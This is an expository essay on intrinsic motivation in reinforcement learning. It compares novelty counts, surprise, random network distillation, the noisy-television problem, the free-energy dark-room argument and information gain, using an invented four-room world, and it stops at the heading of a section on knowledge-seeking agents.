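# Curiosity and Empowerment as Motives Without an Assigned Task

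## What it means for a motive to need no task

In artificial intelligence and robotics, intrinsic motivation is a drive to act that comes from the novelty, information, learning or control an activity offers, without anyone attaching a reward to its outcome. The term comes from psychologists, who wanted a word for behaviour that seems to have no payoff beyond itself, such as infants grasping, biting and throwing unfamiliar objects, or adults doing crosswords. Computer scientists adopted the idea in the hope of building machines that would explore and acquire skills without instructions for each one. A recent review, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), lists several competing formal theories, including information-gain maximisation (seeking whatever teaches the agent most) and empowerment (seeking situations where the agent's actions make a difference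 it can sense).

An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, over and over: a robot, a program, a rat. At each step it receives an observation, which may show only a small part of the world, and picks an action. The action may change the world, and the next observation arrives. A reward function attaches a number to each step. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions, written $\pi$) with the highest value of

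$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the histories that the policy might produce, and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) sets out the problem in this standard form. The formula does not specify where $r_t$ comes from. Usually an engineer supplies it, for example as points in a game, metres walked by a robot or food eaten by a simulated animal. These are extrinsic rewards, which score outcomes someone has chosen in advance. An intrinsic objective instead computes the reward from the agent's own observations, actions, model or learning, and the usual training algorithms can maximise it just as readily.

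### The complaint against designed rewards

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) began by objecting that designers must tailor a utility function, which scores situations by how desirable they are, to one system and one task, and then adjust it case by case. Designers must also translate the task into terms that the function can score. A reward for forward speed, for example, suits a walking robot but is useless for a robot arm on a bench. Fitness functions in evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by selection, have the same problem.

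Klyubin and colleagues looked to biology for a solution and found a partial one in homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps certain variables, such as body temperature and sugar level, within bounds. The mechanism, in which a deviation triggers an action that reduces it, is simple and much the same everywhere. But the variables are products of evolution and differ from one phylum to the next. Other quantities that plausibly guide behaviour are just as specific to particular organisms. They mention the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's standing in its group and the money in a person's bank account, each of which is useful to only one of the three.

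But all three increase what the agent can do. Sugar gives the bacterium time to reach more places, standing gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more options. Players of the board game Othello had already found that "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, is a rough guide to who is better off. Empowerment, which generalises this idea, is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions could carry into its own later sensor readings.

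Later work also aims to save engineering labour. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* presents intrinsic reward as a way to reduce the handcrafting and tuning of task-specific rewards, and so as a step towards a "task independent learner". It also describes combining the intrinsic signal with a task reward using a predefined formula. This can work well, but it shows little about whether a motive needs a task, because the designer has chosen both a task and the formula.

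A second complaint came from the theory of universal agents. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to collect reward in any computable environment. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as an ideal. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, pointed out that even this agent is not fully autonomous, because it needs a "teacher" to define its tasks by supplying rewards. In the journal version, Orseau (2014) went a little further and wrote that AIXI is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. His alternative, the knowledge-seeking agent, has no teacher and aims to explore its world completely.

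Klyubin and colleagues have a different complaint from Orseau's, and a formula could answer one without answering the other. Klyubin and colleagues want a function that an engineer can use on different machines without rewriting it. AIXI already has one, because "maximise whatever number arrives on the reward channel" is the same instruction in every environment. Orseau objects that somebody outside the agent still decides what makes the number go up.

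### Internal is not the same as intrinsic

Moving the reward inside an agent changes only where the reward arises, even if the agent no longer needs a teacher. For example, a robot that monitors its own battery and seeks a charger when the level drops doesn't need anyone to give it points.

In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) reviewed psychologists' accounts, found them not operational and sometimes inconsistent, and offered a formal typology of computational approaches in their place. In a sequel, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they separated two distinctions that roboticists had often treated as one. Whether a motivation is internal or external depends on where the reward originates, while whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the kind of reward. Their example is a child doing homework. If he works to avoid punishment by his parents, his motivation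 is external and extrinsic. If he works because he thinks it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, because nobody else is pressuring him, but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to the job. His motivation is intrinsic only if he does the homework for fun.

The example relies on doing a thing for its own sake, and Oudeyer and Kaplan admit that this can be circular, because fun can itself seem like a separate reward, in which case no motivation is intrinsic. They therefore went back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s grouped properties such as novelty, surprisingness, complexity and ambiguity under the name "collative variables". All of them depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what is present with what came before, or what happened with what the animal expected. Building on this, Oudeyer and Kaplan call a motivation intrinsic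 if it depends primarily on such comparisons, independently of what the signals mean. This excludes any measure that assumes a given signal represents energy, temperature or colour.

By that criterion hunger is internal and extrinsic. The classical models of homeostasis, as *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* describes them, assume that animals minimise the deviation of key physiological variables from setpoints. A bare-bones version for blood glucose would be

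$$r = -(g - g^*)^2$$

with $g$ the current level and $g^*$ the target. To write this down one has to know which channel carries glucose and what the right number is. Now imagine that someone swaps the wires, so that the glucose reading arrives on the skin-temperature channel and the other way round. The formula would have the animal adjusting its skin temperature to a glucose target. A reward for meeting combinations of readings that have rarely occurred before would come through the swap unharmed, since the counts are the same whatever the channels are called.

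In the 1950s, as Oudeyer and Kaplan recount, psychologists tried to explain curiosity as a drive like hunger, which arises from a deficit in the tissues. Montgomery proposed a drive to explore, and Harlow a drive to manipulate. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration works differently, because the general tendency to explore is not a response to a bodily disturbance that exploring then corrects.

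*Learning autonomy in two or three steps* reports a proposal by Baldassarre that extrinsic motivations depend on needs detected in the visceral body, and intrinsic ones on levels of skill and knowledge detected directly in the brain. This also makes hunger extrinsic, but the distinction is hard to apply to robots, which have no viscera and whose battery gauge and camera both send numbers to the same processor. Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. This rules out using a simulator's record of the robot's true position, for example, but not the battery gauge, which the robot can read. Taken alone, it is therefore looser than Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, which is the closest to the sense that matters for motives without a task, in which the formula specifies no goal in the world.

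A measure can meet Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion and still direct a robot toward something its engineer chose. They allow a channel to be anything from the colour of a pixel to the presence of a face in the image, and they allow a measure to use only some of the robot's channels. If an engineer computes novelty only on the output of a face detector, the formula doesn't depend on what that output means, as the criterion requires, but the robot will take an interest in faces.

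### Three senses of "task-independent"

The phrase "task-independent" covers more than one claim. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure that Klyubin's group had proposed eight years earlier, list "universal" and "task-independent" as separate virtues. By universal they mean that the measure applies to every possible interaction between an agent and a world, provided one can express it in probabilities. By task-independent they mean that it makes no reference to a specific goal or an external reward state. There is also a stronger reading, which Orseau's talk of a completely autonomous agent invites. The three senses are these:

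1. The formula names no goal, object or preferred state.
2. The same formula applies unchanged to any body and any environment.
3. No free choice by a designer affects what the agent ends up seeking.

A motive can favour no particular state without applying in every environment, and vice versa. Mobility in Othello favours no particular board position, but it makes sense only where rules define the legal moves. AIXI's objective of maximising the reward channel applies in any environment, but it specifies one input as the thing to maximise.

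Formulas for curiosity and empowerment plausibly need no task in the first two senses. They have no terms for food, a score or a place, and they require little more than a set of actions, a set of observations and some probabilities connecting them. The dispute is about the third sense, in which no choice by a designer affects what the agent seeks.

A free choice would count against it only if the choice changed the order in which the agent ranks situations. Measuring information with natural logarithms instead of base 2 multiplies every score by about 0.69, so the agent prefers the same situations as before. Salge and colleagues say the formalism should keep the same structure in most situations "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters", but they also say that several choices in how to apply it can affect the outcome. The only way to check how minor these are is to change them and observe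 what the agent prefers.

The designer must also first choose which formula to use. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but has high empowerment there is in a perfectly satisfactory state by that measure, but an unsatisfactory one by the curiosity measures. Both kinds of formula are task-independent in the first two senses, yet they differ on whether the agent should stay where it is, so choosing between them gives the designer some influence over what the agent seeks. It is harder to say whether this amounts to setting a disguised task. That probably depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the choice determines.

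### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Most of these objectives use three quantities from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for the transmission of messages. With logarithms to base 2, all three are measured in bits.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about the value of a variable $X$ before anyone sees it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. The entropies of independent variables add, so twenty fair coins have 20 bits in total.

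Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable tells about another. It is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If she always reports it correctly, her report carries 1 bit of information about the toss. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if she is describing some other coin, it carries none. This quantity, called mutual information, is the same in both directions, so it cannot show by itself which of two things caused the other.

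The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In most of what follows, $Q$ is what an agent believed before an observation and $P$ is what it believes afterwards. If it thought a coin equally likely to land heads or tails and then sees heads, the divergence is 1 bit. The divergence depends on the order of the two beliefs, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Going from an even belief to a 90 per cent belief in heads gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits, while the reverse change gives about 0.74 bits.

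When the unreliable friend says "heads", the listener's belief in heads rises from 50 to 90 per cent, a divergence of 0.53 bits. A report of "tails" produces the same divergence. Mutual information is the average divergence over all possible reports, which is why it is also 0.53 bits.

None of the three quantities depends on what the outcomes are called, so painting a crown over the heads side of a coin doesn't change them. This is why they fit Berlyne's collative variables so well. In a passage that Oudeyer and Kaplan quote, Berlyne said that novelty, complexity and the other variables could all be expressed in information-theoretic terms. He added that he meant subjective uncertainty, which depends on the probabilities the animal assigns. Two agents with different beliefs can therefore get different amounts of information from the same coin.

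### The four rooms

We can compare these objectives in a small invented world with four rooms and one agent that sees only lamps and pixels.

That restriction follows Klyubin and colleagues, who define what an agent does solely by what it perceives, rather than looking for a correct description from outside. Their example is a person turning the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if judged by the page visible afterwards, but not if judged by what the person sees and feels while turning it. In the four rooms, the agent knows which action it has chosen and which room it is in, but it cannot see levers or buttons and has no sense of touch, so an action that changes neither a lamp nor a pixel has no effect as far as it is concerned.

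| Room | What the agent sees | What its actions do | What it knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | The same blank view at every step | Nothing | That the view never changes |
| Static room | 20 pixels, each black or white with probability 1/2, drawn afresh at every step | Nothing | That the pixels are random and independent of one another, of earlier pictures and of its actions |
| Lever room | One lamp, on or off | Put a lever up or down | That the lamp either follows the lever (up is on, down is off) or opposes it (up is off, down is on), each rule having probability 1/2 |
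| Hall | Four lamps, one of them lit | Press one of four buttons | That each button lights its own lamp and puts out the other three |

In the lever room, one of the two rules holds from the start and never changes. Which one it is is the only fact about the world that the agent doesn't know. Effects appear in the next observation. Doors join the rooms, and walking through one takes one step, but unless stated otherwise the agent stays in its current room and the question is what that room offers.

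This world has no reward. An engineer could easily add one by awarding a point for every step on which the third lamp in the hall is lit, and a competent learner would then walk to the hall and keep pressing the third button. That reward is tied to a particular lamp, so if the engineer swapped the third lamp with the first, pressing the third button would no longer earn points. An intrinsic objective has to produce its preferences from the table alone, where no lamp is better than another. The static room can show 1,048,576 different pictures, and no amount of study will help the agent predict the next one. The lever room has one thing left to find out. The hall has nothing left to find out, although every press of a different button changes what the agent sees.

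## Novelty and surprise

An engineer can reward an agent for exploring by tallying the states it has visited and scoring the rare ones higher. A state here is whatever description of its situation the agent keeps. In the four rooms, that is the room it is in and what it sees there. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far, including the present one, the usual count-based bonus is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

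so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent may still be about that state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that added a bonus of this form to an ordinary task reward, which made it possible to bound how far the agent would fall short of the best possible behaviour. The bonus was meant to help with the task, and it becomes a motive in its own right only if the engineer removes the task reward.

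A bonus of $1/N(s)$ would also favour rare states, but it fades faster. Over the first hundred visits to one state, it adds up to about 5.2, compared with 18.6 for the square-root version. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that any algorithm whose bonus stays below a fixed multiple of $1/N$ explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

Counting breaks down in large worlds. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count is zero before the visit and the tally can't tell a new building from a slightly different view of the same corridor. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". Their agent has a density model, which gives every image a probability. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image just before the model learns from it and $\rho'$ the probability just after. The pseudo-count is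 then

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the model simply counts how often each image appears, and an image has come up once in ten observations, $\rho$ is 1/10, $\rho'$ is 2/11 and the formula gives exactly 1. A model that treats similar images alike gives a positive pseudo-count even to an image the agent has never seen, if it resembles familiar ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with traps in nearly every room and very few points to find, most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

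### Novelty in bits

Novelty can also be measured in bits. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define it as $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the share of the agent's visits that went to state $s$. A state that received a quarter of the visits has a novelty of 2 bits, and one that received a thousandth has a novelty of about 10.

Unlike the square-root bonus, the bonus $-\log p(s)$ need not fade. An agent that divides its time equally among four states earns 2 bits at every step indefinitely. The average of $-\log p(s)$ over the agent's visits is the entropy of those visits, so an agent that maximises this average in the long run spreads its time as evenly as it can over the states it can reach. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, treat entropy methods as a separate family from curiosity because they reward variety whether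 or not the agent can predict it. They mention experiments in which mice preferred highly variable stimuli even after becoming familiar with them.

Belikov separates the entropy of all visited states from the entropy of the next state given the present one. In the hall, an agent that presses the four buttons in a fixed rotation has 2 bits of the first and 0 bits of the second, because the current lamp determines the next. An agent that presses the buttons at random has 2 bits of each.

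### Surprise

Surprise depends on the agent's predictions rather than its tally. It is

$$r_t = -\log_2 p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation it then received, in view of the last observation and its own action. Something can be novel without being surprising, such as a lamp that the agent lights for the first time with a button it knows. And a coin it has tossed a thousand times is no longer novel, but each toss still carries 1 bit of surprise.

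*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines curiosity with this formula. If the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, the formula reduces, apart from constants, to the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation. This is why the literature uses "surprise" and "prediction error" almost interchangeably.

The table below shows the value of each measure in the four rooms. The count column is calculated for an agent that has made 100 observations in the room, spread evenly where its actions allow.

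| Room | Surprise | Count bonus at the 100th observation | Highest entropy of what the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0 bits | 0.10 | 0 bits |
| Static room | 20 bits at every step | About 1 | 20 bits |
| Lever room | 1 bit, once | 0.14 | 1 bit |
| Hall | 0 bits | 0.20 | 2 bits |

In the static room, every picture has probability $2^{-20}$ (1 in 1,048,576) and so carries 20 bits of surprise. In the lever room, when the agent first moves the lever, it predicts a 50% chance that the lamp will light. The result carries 1 bit of surprise and reveals the rule, so the agent predicts the lamp perfectly from then on. It already knows the rules of the cupboard and the hall.

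Every measure ranks the static room first by a wide margin. The order of the other rooms depends on the measure. Surprise ranks the lever room above the hall, while counts and entropy reverse that order. Counting doesn't help, because the agent would see about 1,280 pictures on average before any picture repeated.

### Two learned versions

Researchers had to replace counts and probability tables with neural networks to compute these rewards in environments observed as images. Two of these designs became standard baselines.

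Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, began from the problem of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will go, so prediction error over pixels stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. Their remedy was to predict something other than pixels:

1. An encoder network turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, its features.
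2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action came between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve the guess.
3. A forward model takes the features of the present image and the chosen action, and predicts the features of the next image.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by a constant.

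All the networks keep training while the agent acts, so the reward for a transition falls as it becomes familiar. The encoder learns only features that help identify the agent's actions. Leaves don't help with that, so the features should stop representing them, and they should no longer cause prediction error.

In a maze built in the game Doom, with the goal about 350 steps from the start, an agent with this bonus achieved a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, probably two out of three, since the researchers ran each method three times. An agent without curiosity never succeeded, and neither did one that predicted pixels. In Super Mario Bros, with no reward from the game, the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying cut off its access to new parts of the game.

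Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without predicting the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) set the weights of a "target" network at random and never change them. This network turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, trains on the images the agent encounters and tries to reproduce the target's output for each. The reward is the predictor's squared error. Neural networks do better on inputs like those they have trained on, so the error is large for unfamiliar images and small for familiar ones, which makes RND a learned substitute for a visit count. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor mostly on handwritten zeros, with varying numbers of another digit mixed in. Its error on new examples of that other digit fell as the digit's share of the training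 images grew.

Agents trained on both the game's points and the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the rooms. But RND found no positive reward in Pitfall!, and in Private Eye it scored about an eighth of the human average.

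Later work made these results look less like a steady advance. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several recent bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games, and on easy games a bonus could make the agent worse. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from the learning algorithm and the amount of training (most of the RND experiments ran for nearly two billion frames). *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, to correct inconsistencies in the size of the reward. Kutscher and colleagues trained 20 drives in a simulated fruit fly, including Pathak's method and RND, and found that a skill-discovery method from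 another family best matched the behaviour and brain activity of real flies.

### The noisy television

The static room is a version of a well-known thought experiment, the noisy television, in which an agent rewarded for surprise watches a screen of white noise and can never learn to predict the next frame. Burda and colleagues show in their large-scale study that even when an agent has a perfect model of the world, the average surprise of a transition equals its entropy, so the agent will seek out the transitions with the most entropy. In the four rooms, those are all in the static room.

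They had not seen this happen in their games, so they built an environment to test for it. It was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. Agents that received only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak's features and with features from a random network. In long enough runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the distraction was not always permanent. These agents also earned a reward at the goal, so the experiment does not show what an agent motivated only by curiosity would have done.

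Randomness can trap an agent even when its environment contains no television. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared their method with an agent rewarded for errors in predicting what happens next. The game software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, a standard way to keep agents from memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error agent averaged 400 points. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms because, at the boundary, it could never predict whether one more step would take it across.

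*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes another natural trap in Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes. Leaving and re-entering a maze resets the banks to random places, so an agent with Pathak's curiosity learned to go in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

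### Do the repairs work?

Pathak's features should solve the static room as the table describes it. The agent's actions have no effect there, so the pixels don't help the inverse model predict which action the agent took, and training doesn't favor features that preserve them. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise, their agent still scored perfectly in a maze where the version that predicts pixels did much worse because of the noise.

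Suppose the static room has a button, and the picture changes only when the agent presses it. The inverse model can detect a press only if the features preserve some of the picture's random content. If they keep ten of the pixels, a new picture will match the old one in those pixels only once in 1,024 presses, so the inverse model is almost always right. But each press then produces ten bits of surprise that no learning can remove. Burda's television, which had a channel changer, slowed these agents as it slowed the others.

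The same features can also leave out too much. Burda and colleagues point out that the inverse model need not represent things the agent cannot immediately affect, even if they matter to it. A car driven by someone else would be an example.

RND avoids the problem in a different way. Its target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor can in principle always learn the answer. But in the static room almost every image is new, and the predictor would have to learn hundreds of thousands of them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with photographs. RND and Pathak's method, which had both explored well without this action, explored badly when it was available. They concluded that RND remains vulnerable when the distraction contains many new states.

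Other experiments agree, though the size of the effect varies. In the maze of *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), RND performed much worse once the agent could trigger the noise itself. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent carries the television with it, RND gave the screen a higher reward than any other situation the researchers measured. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put noise in one room of a small maze. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained by a rival method, but its success rate at reaching the goal fell by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

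Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to separate noise from ignorance directly. Their model makes two predictions for each pixel, its expected value $\hat{s}$ and the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ that it should show because of noise alone. The reward, averaged over pixels, is

$$r = (s - \hat{s})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2$$

where $\eta$ is a number the designer chooses. In the static room, coding black as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction is 1/2 and the squared error is always 1/4. The variance is also 1/4. With $\eta = 1$ the reward is therefore zero, and the room is worth no more than the cupboard. With $\eta = 2$, the value the researchers used in Mario and Space Invaders, it is $-1/4$, and an agent would rather sit in the cupboard. With $\eta = 0$ the static room is the best place in the world again. So a single setting decides whether the agent seeks noise, ignores it or avoids it, which counts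 against task-independence in the third sense.

The repair did well in tests. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, a noise-triggering action greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected the repaired one. The lever room shows how the repair could fail. Before the first pull, the model predicts 1/2 for the lamp, so its squared error will be 1/4. An agent that attributes this error to ignorance gets a reward of 1/4 for finding out the rule, but one that mistakes it for noise gets no reward and has no reason to touch the lever. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where a curious agent most needs them.

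Pathak and colleagues say that rewards based on counts of visited states can also attract an agent to noise, whereas Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents given count-based bonuses reliably avoided noisy televisions. Both can be right, because the result depends on whether the agent counts images or locations. Information gain and learning progress instead reward improvement in the agent's beliefs or predictions. Known noise cannot provide this improvement, but Mantiuk and colleagues found that their version of information gain still drew an agent onto slippery ice whose randomness it could not reduce.

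### The dark room

Reversing the sign of surprise produces an agent that seeks what it can predict. It would avoid the static room and prefer the cupboard, where nothing surprises it. It would also have a reason to leave the lever alone, since the first pull produces a bit of surprise.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle, which holds that organisms act and perceive in ways that keep the surprise of their sensations low. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and is easier to compute. Critics replied that an animal built this way should find a dark, silent room and stay there until it starved, an objection that became known as the dark-room problem.

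In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark answered the objection that a surprise-minimizing organism would stay in a dark room. They argued that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an organism's model includes what evolution has built into it. A creature that expects food, light and a changing scene will find a dark room surprising and leave, so only a creature adapted to dark rooms would be content in one.

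That explains why animals don't sit in the dark, but it puts the goal into the prior. Suppose an agent's prior assigns a 97 per cent probability to seeing the third lamp in the hall lit, and divides the other 3 per cent among everything else it could see. Seeing the third lamp lit then carries about 0.04 bits of surprise, and any other sight carries at least 5 bits. To keep surprise low, the agent will leave the cupboard, walk to the hall and keep pressing the third button. An engineer could get the same behaviour by giving the agent a point for lighting the third lamp.

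This works for any reward. If $U(o)$ is the reward for observation $o$, one can set the prior to $p(o) = 2^{U(o)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

$$-\log_2 p(o) = \log_2 Z - U(o)$$

and minimising surprise is the same as maximising $U$. A bell-shaped prior over blood glucose, centred on $g^*$, makes surprise grow with $(g-g^*)^2$, which is the homeostatic reward from the previous section with its sign reversed. The prior now specifies the channel and the target that made hunger extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion.

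The reply also relies on two meanings of "expect". After a year in the cupboard, an agent would forecast a blank view with complete confidence. The view can still count as surprising only if the prior stays fixed while the forecast changes, and a prior fixed in this way works as a preference. Friston, Thornton and Clark could accept this, since they are writing about organisms, whose preferences evolution supplied. It matters only to someone who hopes that minimising surprise will provide a motive without a goal. Other work in the free-energy tradition rewards exploration directly. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) derives both an entropy bonus and a curiosity bonus from the free-energy principle and tests them on simulated agents in mazes.

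The alternative is to let the agent learn its prior from experience. Berseth and colleagues did this in *SMiRL* (2019), short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. Their agent fits a density model to the states it has seen and receives a reward of $\log p(s)$ for each state it enters. This reward is the negative of the novelty bonus, so familiar states earn more. Without any task reward, agents trained this way learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling over.

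Because their environments kept changing, the surprise-minimising agents didn't settle into a dark room. In Tetris the pieces keep falling, so an agent that does nothing faces a growing pile and one unfamiliar board after another. Clearing rows keeps the board close to the way it has looked before. Burda's curious agents, which were rewarded for surprise, also learned to stay alive, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. The two opposite rewards probably led to the same useful behaviour in large part because staying alive happens to serve both in these games. The four rooms have no falling pieces, so a surprise-minimising agent with a learned prior would walk into the cupboard and stay there.

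## Information gain

An agent can fail to predict an observation because it doesn't know the rule that governs its world, or because the world is random. An agent rewarded for surprise gets a reward in both cases, but one rewarded for information gain gets it only in the first, because information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the rule.

Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses about how its world works and gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $w(h)$. Each hypothesis assigns a probability $p(o \mid h,a)$ to observation $o$ after action $a$. The agent's own forecast is the average of these predictions, weighted by the prior:

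$$\xi(o \mid a) = \sum_h w(h)\,p(o \mid h,a)$$

Once the agent sees $o$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior $w(h \mid a,o) = w(h)\,p(o \mid h,a)/\xi(o \mid a)$. The information gain is the divergence from the prior to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{IG}(o) = \sum_h w(h \mid a,o)\,\log_2\frac{w(h \mid a,o)}{w(h)}$$

The agent has to choose its action before it sees the result, so it needs the average gain over the observations it thinks possible. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $p(o \mid h,a)/\xi(o \mid a)$, and the average becomes

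$$\sum_o \xi(o \mid a)\,\mathrm{IG}(o) = \sum_h w(h) \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(o \mid h,a)}{\xi(o \mid a)}$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the unknown rule and the next observation. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) gives the same formula for whole plans, where it is the mutual information between the environment's unknown parameters and the sensor readings that a series of actions will produce.

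Splitting the logarithm shows that the expected gain is the entropy of the agent's forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts it would make if it knew the rule. The first term is the surprise the agent expects, and subtracting the second removes the part of that surprise that comes from noise.

| Room | Expected surprise | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
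| Cupboard | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Static room | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever room, first pull | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lever room, later pulls | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hall | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The static room drops from first place to a tie for last, because the agent already knows that the pixels are random and learns nothing from another picture. Only the lever room offers a reward. After one pull, the agent has nothing left to learn and no reason to prefer one room to another.

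### The reward depends on what the agent believes

Now suppose the agent enters the lever room 90 per cent sure that the lamp follows the lever. The expected gain from the first pull falls to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

If the lamp does follow the lever, the agent gains only 0.15 bits, because it already expected this. If the lamp does the opposite, it gains 3.32 bits. An agent that was already certain would expect to gain nothing and would have no reason to test its belief, even if the belief was wrong. The lever and the lamp are the same in all these cases, so the reward depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the room.

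Aslanides's thesis on universal agents, *AIXIJS* (2016), defines the gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions give the same gain on average, but they can disagree about a single observation. Suppose the lamp does the opposite of what the true rule predicts one time in ten, whichever rule is true, and the agent that is 90 per cent sure of one rule sees a result that contradicts it. Its belief in that rule falls to 50 per cent. The divergence is 0.74 bits, but the entropy of its beliefs has risen by 0.53 bits, so under the second definition the agent receives a negative reward for finding out that it may be wrong. The expected gain from the pull is 0.21 bits under both definitions. An agent that plans by its own expectations will therefore act the same way under either, but an algorithm that trains on the rewards it actually receives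 might not.

The static room offers no information gain only because the agent knows exactly how random it is. If each pixel instead had its own unknown bias towards black, which the agent thought equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the first picture would be expected to give about 5.6 bits of information about the 20 biases. The expected gain would fall as the agent's estimates settled, but an agent that looked one step ahead would still choose the static room over the lever for the first 12 pictures. It would be learning something true about the room, though the pixels would be no more useful to it than before.

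### Knowledge-seeking agents

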